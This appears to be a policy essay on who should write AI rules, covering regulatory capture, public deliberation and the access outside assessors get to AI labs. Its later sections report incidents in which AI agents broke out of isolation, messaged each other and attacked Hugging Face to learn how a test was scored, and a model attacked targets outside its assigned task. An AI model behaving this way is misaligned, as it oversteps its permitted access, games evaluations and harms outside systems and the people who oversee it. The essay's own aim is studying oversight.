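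Under any of these substitutes, companies still need to comply and supply information, but a government can, at least in principle, do without their consent to the rules. Licensing and liability work better when the government also has good information, and officials with their own expertise can use every other method more effectively. A government that adopted only one of the five methods would probably achieve less than it expected.

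### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture is the usual reason given for not letting companies help write the rules, even under supervision and even though the substitutes are expensive. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and Dickinson applies this to large technology companies.

Companies can win rules that harm the public because a few companies each gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose weakening a testing rule would save five AI developers $100 million each and cost 300 million people $3 each in added risk. The companies would gain $500 million and the public would lose $900 million, so the change would do more harm than good. But each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to a legislator over $3.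 Even people who care can leave the effort to others and benefit just as much if those others succeed. Legislators therefore hear mainly from the companies, and the weaker rule may pass.

This argument may be less reliable for a catastrophic risk, since people who fear for their lives have more than $3 at stake. They may make testing an election issue, but they are less likely to follow a dispute over how many hours a test should last, which could matter just as much. The companies may also disagree. A large developer may want an expensive rule that its smaller rivals can't afford, in which case capture would produce a stricter rule, though not necessarily a safer one.

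An industry can also capture a regulator by influencing what the regulator tells the government. In his 2006 review of research on capture, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó discusses models in which a regulator learns something, such as a company's true costs, that would let the government reduce the company's profits. The company then has a reason to reward the regulator for keeping quiet, perhaps with a well-paid job later.

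A company can influence a rule without rewarding the official who writes it. For example, a company might have tried two safety tests, one costing $50 million that finds most dangerous behaviour and one costing $5 million that misses a good deal of it. It might then send the regulator accurate results, but only from models on which the cheaper test did well. An honest official who sees only those results may require the cheaper test. Excluding the company from the drafting wouldn't prevent this, so Hauser's position has the same weakness. The regulator would need the right to see all the results, and someone able to notice which ones were missing.

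Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, even if nobody offers them anything. If they trained with company engineers, talk to them every week and hope for their respect, they may start to regard the industry's worries as serious and everyone else's as naive. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, recommends a new industry-backed body that would set safety standards for frontier models under federal oversight, with industry representatives sharing in its governance. A critic makes a similar complaint about this plan in Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, arguing that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body built to look for threats to national security and public safety might do that well but give little attention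 to other harms.

Several of the substitutes are open to capture because the people overseeing companies can come to share the industry's outlook. Inspectors who work inside a company get to know its staff, and experts hired from the industry bring its way of thinking with them. Dickinson treats the risk of capture as a reason to avoid special rules for new technologies. Khan wants supervision that is "truly independent", but that is hard to arrange. Ordinary courts are somewhat less exposed, since their judges hear many kinds of cases and don't work constantly with AI engineers.

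### Showing that capture happened

Carpenter and Moss reply that people often allege capture without showing what the rule would have been if the industry had not intervened. Companies may like a rule because it is sensible, or because it imposes the same costs on their rivals.

Some of the critics' examples don't pass this test. Hiltzik describes how Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, asked Congress in 2022 to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That agency was overworked and short of money, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. The request is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but it doesn't show that the industry got a weaker rule. Hiltzik also doubts that CAISI can be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards at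 its parent agency. But by his account, nearly every academic research institution belongs to it too. To show capture, he would need to identify a standard that changed because the companies wanted it to.

A draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers is stronger evidence because it can be compared with existing state laws. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the leaked draft would override state requirements on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would also let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and critics thought its threshold for blocking a dangerous model was so high that the government might never use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. The draft went further than the company's public position, which gives lawmakers a good reason to read company drafts sceptically. But because it is only a proposal, it can't show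 that capture took place. Finding out whether industry participation generally weakens rules requires studies that compare the rules themselves.

The demand for a comparison also applies to those who want companies involved. Leamer and Chilukuri warn that rules written without the industry would be obsolete or even harmful, but they don't show what those rules would have looked like either.

### A government without the staff or the will

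All five substitutes require a government that wants to use them and has people who can. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* claims that no one in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, and that the companies causing the disruption should devise the rules. Third Way's complaint about CAISI's budget gives this claim some support. But a legislature could multiply that $15 million budget many times and still spend far less than a single large data centre costs. A shortage of staff is a reason to hire, and perhaps to take more advice from companies in the meantime, but it doesn't show that companies must make the rules.

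More staff won't fix rules that have become hard to change. According to Dickinson, American agencies have accumulated so many procedural duties that they often avoid making new rules and rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead. Rules could therefore become obsolete, as Leamer predicts, even at an agency full of experts.

The lack of will is harder to fix. Khan told NPR that the Trump administration has "no real interest in enforcing the law against powerful companies". The FTC has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but Khan doubts it will be serious while their chief executives have private lunches with the president. She puts her hopes in Congress and the state attorneys general. The states are a real alternative as long as their laws survive, but Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of those laws, and so would a bipartisan frontier safety proposal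 in Congress.

The administration has sometimes restricted companies without first getting their agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. But neither restriction lasted. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Officials had imposed the restrictions without consulting the companies and then bargained with them in private, which probably gave the companies more influence over the outcome than a public seat on a drafting committee would have.

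A weak or unwilling government is a problem for both sides, though companies can at least start on voluntary measures without waiting for it. The adviser to the nuclear industry's review body thinks that AI companies will need to build an oversight consortium themselves, because the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. Yet he also says that industries regulate themselves partly out of fear that the government will otherwise impose something worse. If that fear has gone, companies have much less reason to form a strong consortium, and only the fear of disaster remains. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, as a model for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it also depends on the government, since it enforces laws that Congress passed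 and the SEC supervises it.

Khan traces the lack of will to what she calls a "crisis of governance", in which large political donations have distorted Congress and judges have grown reluctant to restrain companies. Keeping AI companies out of drafting the rules would not stop them from spending money on elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Leamer's group is affiliated with, backed five House Democrats in one week in April 2026.

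## The case that the public must decide

The second rival view is that the public should decide how much danger to live with, because the public bears the risk. Even if AI companies are kept out of the drafting, officials and their advisers could still make that decision without the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the autumn of 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that nobody elected him to make that choice, and wants AI governance to be, at a minimum, representative, transparent and accountable. Knowing how to build a model gives Altman no special insight into how much harm other people should accept, though he may be right that the trade is worth making.

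### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose engineers agree that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and that it will speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so on a simple count the model is worth releasing. But more engineering won't settle whether to release it, because someone who accepts every number could still object that a million deaths at once could wreck a society, or that the people who would die never agreed to the risk.

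Cremer and Kemp (2021), who worked at research centres on human extinction and global catastrophe at Oxford and Cambridge, made this argument against their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They objected that the field's most influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes any failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if a nuclear war wiped it out. Anyone who accepts the definition will see slowing technology as dangerous, while many others would see it as a precaution.

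Cremer and Kemp therefore want scholars to separate the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Expertise matters a great deal in estimating likelihood, but it gives nobody special authority on the ethics. Amodei's proposal, for example, would let the government block models that present unacceptable risks. Testers can measure how often a model gives useful help with a weapon, but someone else has to decide what rate is unacceptable.

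This argument doesn't require ordinary citizens to set the threshold themselves, because elected legislators make value judgements all the time and voters can remove them. The principle that people who bear a risk should decide on it is also hard to apply to a technology that crosses borders. If American voters approve a dangerous model, people in India bear some of the risk without having had a vote.

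### Would the public decide better?

People may have a right to share in decisions that could kill them, even if they decide badly. Cremer and Kemp think the public would decide well, partly because small groups of similar people tend to make the same mistakes.

A large group of laypeople can be right more often than a small group of experts if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 11 experts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a containment system will hold. If each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 99% of the time. If they all had the same teachers and rely on the same theory, they may be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80% of the time. A majority of 101 laypeople who are each right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent,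 would be right about 98% of the time.

But if the question is misleading enough that each layperson is right only 45% of the time, the crowd's majority is right about 16% of the time. Laypeople can also make the same mistakes, especially if they follow the same news. And 11 experts from different disciplines and countries might solve the original problem without help from the public.

In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model and simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better but similar ones. But in their model, the problem-solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better. The result may apply to finding a safe design, but it is little help in deciding how much to give up for safety, because people's values differ on that question.

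Cremer and Kemp's other practical argument is that democracy is a fail-safe, since voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that might kill a large share of them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. They also acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. That caution is useful when the technology is the main danger, but less so when the technology would have prevented a worse one.

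In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) use "expertocracy" to mean a system that favours technical expertise and consults everyone else only symbolically. They list seven kinds of expertise, which they call "non-substitutable", held by engineers, academics, elected representatives, civil society groups, industry, affected communities and international partners. People harmed by an algorithm, for instance, know things that an audit or a simulation will miss. Under their proposal, public comment periods would be enough for low-risk uses of AI, and citizen panels and workshops would deliberate on medium-risk ones. For high-risk uses, the groups would share binding decisions and could veto them.

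Industry is on that list, so AI companies would apparently get a veto too. *The Last Vote* begins by criticizing rule by experts and ends by giving leaders in technology, academia and business more power than most of their advocates ask for. How much the vetoes would protect the public depends on what happens when the groups disagree. Any group could keep a model off the market if its release required unanimous approval, but the industry could block every restriction if models could be sold unless all the groups agreed to restrict them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also admit that they have no clear method for choosing who speaks for a community, and few means of making powerful companies comply.

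### The Cambridge review board

The best-known American test of lay judgement on a feared technology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 and 1977. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists, including several at Harvard, worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. Scientists had debated the dangers at the Asilomar meeting in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Harvard planned its laboratory for work at P3, the second-highest of the guidelines' four containment levels.

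Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longstanding critic of Harvard, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on work at P3 and above. The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which had eight members, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. Its chair was a heating-oil dealer and former mayor. The others were a physician, a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic trained in physics and philosophy.

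The members spent roughly a hundred hours on hearings and meetings over about four months, and the city extended the moratorium while they worked. They questioned scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research argued their cases and cross-examined each other. Each side had a reason to expose what the other left out, an advantage that a briefing from one institution wouldn't have given the members.

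In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. Laboratories would have to train their staff, use weakened bacteria for all P3 work, check the purity of their strains, and monitor whether the organisms escaped or survived in workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee would include a community representative, and a new city committee would oversee the work. The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

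In February the council passed an ordinance that largely followed the recommendations. It allowed P3 research and banned work at P4, the highest level. It also covered private laboratories in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines applied only to research that the agency funded.

Vellucci and many of the critics had wanted much tougher limits, so the board is good evidence that laypeople can study a frightening technology without simply voting to stop it. It is weaker evidence that its members made the research safer, because the feared epidemics also didn't occur in cities that relied on the NIH guidelines alone, and nobody can tell whether the extra monitoring prevented anything. The board also gave the research a form of public consent that Harvard's own safety committee couldn't have provided.

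The board was still an unusual group. The city manager chose its members instead of drawing them by lot, and at least three had medical experience. Much of the detailed history also comes from Krimsky, a board member who later wrote about the controversy in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Recent assemblies on AI have usually tried to get closer to a cross-section of the public. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends. They heard from experts, discussed AI in groups and wrote messages for Belgian and European politicians. An opinion poll of 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the value of such a panel lies in what its members conclude after learning about the subject.

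The panel had little chance of changing the EU AI Act, because negotiators had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, before the panel first met. The participants could hope to influence how governments applied the Act, or what they did next.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. This design shows how opinions change with discussion. But the topic was how chatbots should behave, and Meta kept the power to decide what to do with the answers.

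Both exercises could only advise, which put them below the line Arnstein drew between being heard and having power. The Cambridge board was also advisory, but its position was more favourable because it faced a specific yes-or-no decision, the research was on hold until it reported, and a council with legal authority was waiting for its answer.

### What voters said in November 2026

Elections give the public more power than assemblies do, but voters have to express their views on everything at once. In the US elections of November 2026, AI was most directly on the ballot in local votes about data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The Cato Institute's *Three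 Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

It is harder to say how much AI affected voters' choice of candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that only 1% of respondents said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of any option. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, based on exit polls.

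These findings are compatible, because a voter can consider many factors major but usually has only one main reason. About nine in ten voters also called government corruption a major factor, according to early results from CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list in the exit poll, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI as "maybe the fourth or fifth" driver of the backlash, but that is a commentator's judgement.

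People can oppose data centres without fearing an AI catastrophe. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) asked 3,915 likely voters whether "the construction of new data centers" was "good or bad for the country", and 52% said bad while 26% said good. The question described data centres as places that store and transmit data, and didn't mention AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

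Some people want AI development to continue but don't want a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Only 29% of these supporters would support a data centre within 10 miles of home.

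In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates over Republican ones by 48% to 25%, and an association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats win. It may have, but the survey recorded voting intentions about three months before the election, and anger at the president could have led people both to oppose data centres and to favour Democrats. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republicans. Nobody has shown how many votes AI changed, and the polls fit a small direct effect at least as well as a large one.

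The evidence of what Americans want from AI policy is better. Austin cites polls in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The last question mentions a drawback, but only a vague one. Someone who says yes might answer differently if the slowdown delayed a medicine or gave China a lead. The answers consistently favour more control, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide which test to require or what result should block a release.

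They also don't become law on their own. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even after a landslide, a strong AI bill would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### What experts can say in reply

Defenders of expert leadership can point out that the public depends on experts for facts and often for the options it chooses between. Even Cremer and Kemp, who want citizens' assemblies to review policy recommendations and a wider group of citizens to approve them, need someone to write those recommendations. If a briefing offers a choice between releasing a model after one month of tests or after three, participants may never consider not building it. Cambridge reduced this problem by hearing from scientists who disagreed with each other, but that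 is harder when most of the people who understand a system work for the company that made it.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen may produce instructions that nobody should publish. A few citizens could examine such results under a duty of confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do in closed hearings, but everyone else would have to trust them. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate the need for secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that the secrecy around American nuclear weapons weakened democratic control and had little verifiable effect in stopping the weapons from spreading.

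An emergency may also leave no time to consult anyone. An assembly that meets over three weekends can't decide how to stop AI agents that are already breaking into a company's computers. Longer-term plans may also be too slow, since Sahoo and Chhawacharia's programme doesn't reach medium-risk uses until its fifth year. But the public can decide in advance who may shut a system down, on what evidence, and when that power expires. Wiblin similarly wants people to draft laws before the next serious incident, because he expects that afterwards the public will be much more involved and the typical legislator in the debate will know much less.

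Acting fast doesn't guarantee acting well. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where the executive used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of the disaster. Leaders may have used more powers because a disaster was already going badly, so this doesn't prove that the powers caused more deaths.

### Replacing leaders or directing them

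The Cambridge case suggests that leaders are still needed when the public takes part, but that their role changes. NIH and its scientific advisers had drafted most of the rules, and researchers on both sides explained the dangers. The board decided which risks it thought residents should accept and added conditions. The council turned the board's advice into law, and the universities had to follow that law. Harvard could argue its case but had no veto, and business leaders played little part. Campaigners against landmines also needed governments to sign the treaty they wanted.

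The public can decide how much risk to accept while relying on policy leaders to enact that decision and on technical experts to inform it. This supports including academics and technologists as advisers but counts against giving them or business leaders the final say.

"Must" also has a different meaning in this argument. When Chilukuri or Leamer says that companies must take part, he is predicting that the rules will fail without them, so a lasting control made without companies would be evidence against his prediction. Austin's claim is mainly about who has the right to decide. Even if a treaty that a few diplomats negotiated in private held for 50 years, someone who shares Austin's view could still say that the diplomats had no right to risk other people's lives.

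## Can outsiders learn what they need to know?

Anyone who decides what to do about a dangerous AI model needs facts about it, and the company that built the model has most of them. The fewer of those facts a government could get otherwise, the more this supports giving companies a role.

A regulator would want to know what a company's models can do, what has gone wrong with them, what the company plans to train next, how it uses models internally, and how well it protects them from theft and stops its own AI agents from escaping. The table lists the main ways to find out.

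| What a regulator needs | What anyone can see | What a law could compel | What still takes willing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How a released model behaves with its safeguards on | Access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and past test results | Advice on how to get the best performance out of a model |
| Incidents | Damage to outside systems, though often not who caused it | Reports by a deadline, logs and transcripts | Someone who recognises an odd event as an incident |
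| Training plans | New data centres and large chip purchases | Notice of training runs above a certain size | Intentions that nobody has written down |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Logs and the company's own risk assessments | Candid accounts of how staff really use the models |
| Security | Breaches that someone makes public | Inspections and test attacks | Warnings about weaknesses that staff already know of |

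The third column lists what a legislature could require, and governments have so far required only some of it. Most of what outsiders have learned about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to give them access.

### A government with its own experts

Chilukuri's complaint that governments don't know what questions to ask applies least to Britain. Its government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget is more than five times that of CAISI, its American counterpart.

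In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests were off during the test. A member of the public couldn't have run this test, because the released version refuses advanced hacking requests. The institute needed skilled staff to design the test, but it also needed OpenAI to provide an unreleased model without its filters.

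The institute doesn't always get what it needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on anything the institute found.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* explains that the company works with both the American and British institutes under voluntary agreements. A government can hire people who know what to ask, but because the agreements are voluntary, OpenAI can still decline to answer them. Britain would need a law to require answers.

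### Finding out what went wrong

Incidents are easier to see from outside, because they often harm someone outside the company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A strict reporting law wouldn't have produced an earlier warning from OpenAI, because companies can only report incidents they have noticed.

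Hugging Face could see the break-in, but finding out why the agents had done it required reading their records inside OpenAI. OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

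These are substantial findings, and an outsider could hardly have made them from Hugging Face's side. But the investigators had little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's, so it is hard to tell how much the public would have missed without the outside investigators.

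The other problem is delay. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and officials could have used that time to look for damage or warn people. Because the company already had the information, a legal deadline for reporting it could have helped.

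California's 15-day reporting deadline probably wouldn't have helped a foreign government whose systems an AI agent had entered, because the reports go to California. The state also defines critical safety incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and cases where models deceive their developers, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. A useful reporting law would have to cover such break-ins and make the company tell the victim.

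California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that count, and no court has tested it. But the lawsuit gives the state the kind of investigative powers Khan recommends, so it can investigate without OpenAI's permission.

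### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Short visits after a disaster are a poor way to learn how a company normally works. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company for weeks or months, could learn more. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit such assessors, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

On 16 November the company announced the first phase. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Each has a different task:

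- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against the company's intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how good OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are.
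- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

The assessors can see things that no outsider could learn by using a released model. Depending on the task, OpenAI gives them intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Transluce will also read models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Those notes may show that a model is hiding an error even if its final answer doesn't.

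Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI sets the limits, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps some of the most valuable information out of the public report, because internal use is the hardest thing to see from outside. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the management will see them, but the public and regulators won't.

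The rules on talking to staff are just as important. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio) that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who lacks approval therefore could not discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI's knowledge.

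Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Even expert assessors therefore have Chilukuri's problem. They know what to ask about AI models in general, but only OpenAI's staff know which odd result people there were worrying about last month.

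Even what employees say candidly may not reach the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees have told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken. But OpenAI could decline to confirm something true and embarrassing, and Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined.

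Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Whether it does is among the first things a regulator would want to know, and someone with an employee's access might learn it by watching how people work.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also think the company has retreated from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls hearing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. The three may resent their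 dismissal, but they saw the negotiations from inside the company, and Transluce's description of its access supports their view.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Although a pilot is a sensible way to begin, and a company has secrets that thieves and rivals want, Altman had promised more, and the outsiders could not hold him to it.

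### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks the terms had led to a public argument. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI wasn't giving the assessors the access it had agreed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover only part of one model's training.

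Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed Meinke had applied public pressure during the talks. He wrote that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

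Their statements don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run could contain an enormous amount of material and still be only part of one model's training. Whether that is enough depends on what Apollo has to establish. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research set out to examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one training run bear mostly on the first question, and they can't show what models did later, when employees were using them for real work.

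Nightingale's researchers argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would be awkward for OpenAI but useful to a regulator, because it would identify a safety claim that nobody outside the company had been able to check. Apollo can issue such a report only because it negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Without that right, readers might mistake a vague report for one that found no problems.

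### How Anthropic's programme differs

Anthropic began its own programme a month earlier. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR much broader access than OpenAI gave Apollo, judging by the terms that the organisations and news reports describe.

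| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Internal records | Those that bear on agreed claims, models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
| Conversations with staff | Approved employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| What the company can withhold | Anything it considers technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
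| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |

These terms also came out of bargaining. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of the company's risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so it may never give access to a critic it dislikes.

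Broad access creates a different difficulty, because someone has to read all the material. Like Khan, Anthropic takes bank supervision as its model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

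A calculation with invented numbers suggests that he has a point. Suppose a company's agents do something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A team that reads 5,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 61% chance of finding nothing. If the team reads 50,000, the chance of missing the problem falls below 1%. But at five minutes per transcript, six people reading 40 hours a week would need about 17 weeks. They can use AI agents to read faster, with the drawbacks that the Hugging Face investigators found. They can also start with the transcripts that the company's own monitors have flagged, but then they will tend to miss what the monitors miss.

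Employees can save assessors time by telling them where to look. Friendly relations with staff may therefore help METR more than additional logs would, as long as METR can still criticise the people who helped it.

### What the law can compel

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote or negotiated the terms of these programmes, and either company could end its own. Laws can remove that choice, and the European Union has gone furthest. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose AI models. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses or sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

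The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act sets mainly by the computing power used in training. The Commission can therefore learn about a powerful model before anyone can use it.

These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how well they work. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may fall outside it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A company could therefore call almost any of the arrangements described above appropriate.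 Charnock and colleagues also find that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable.

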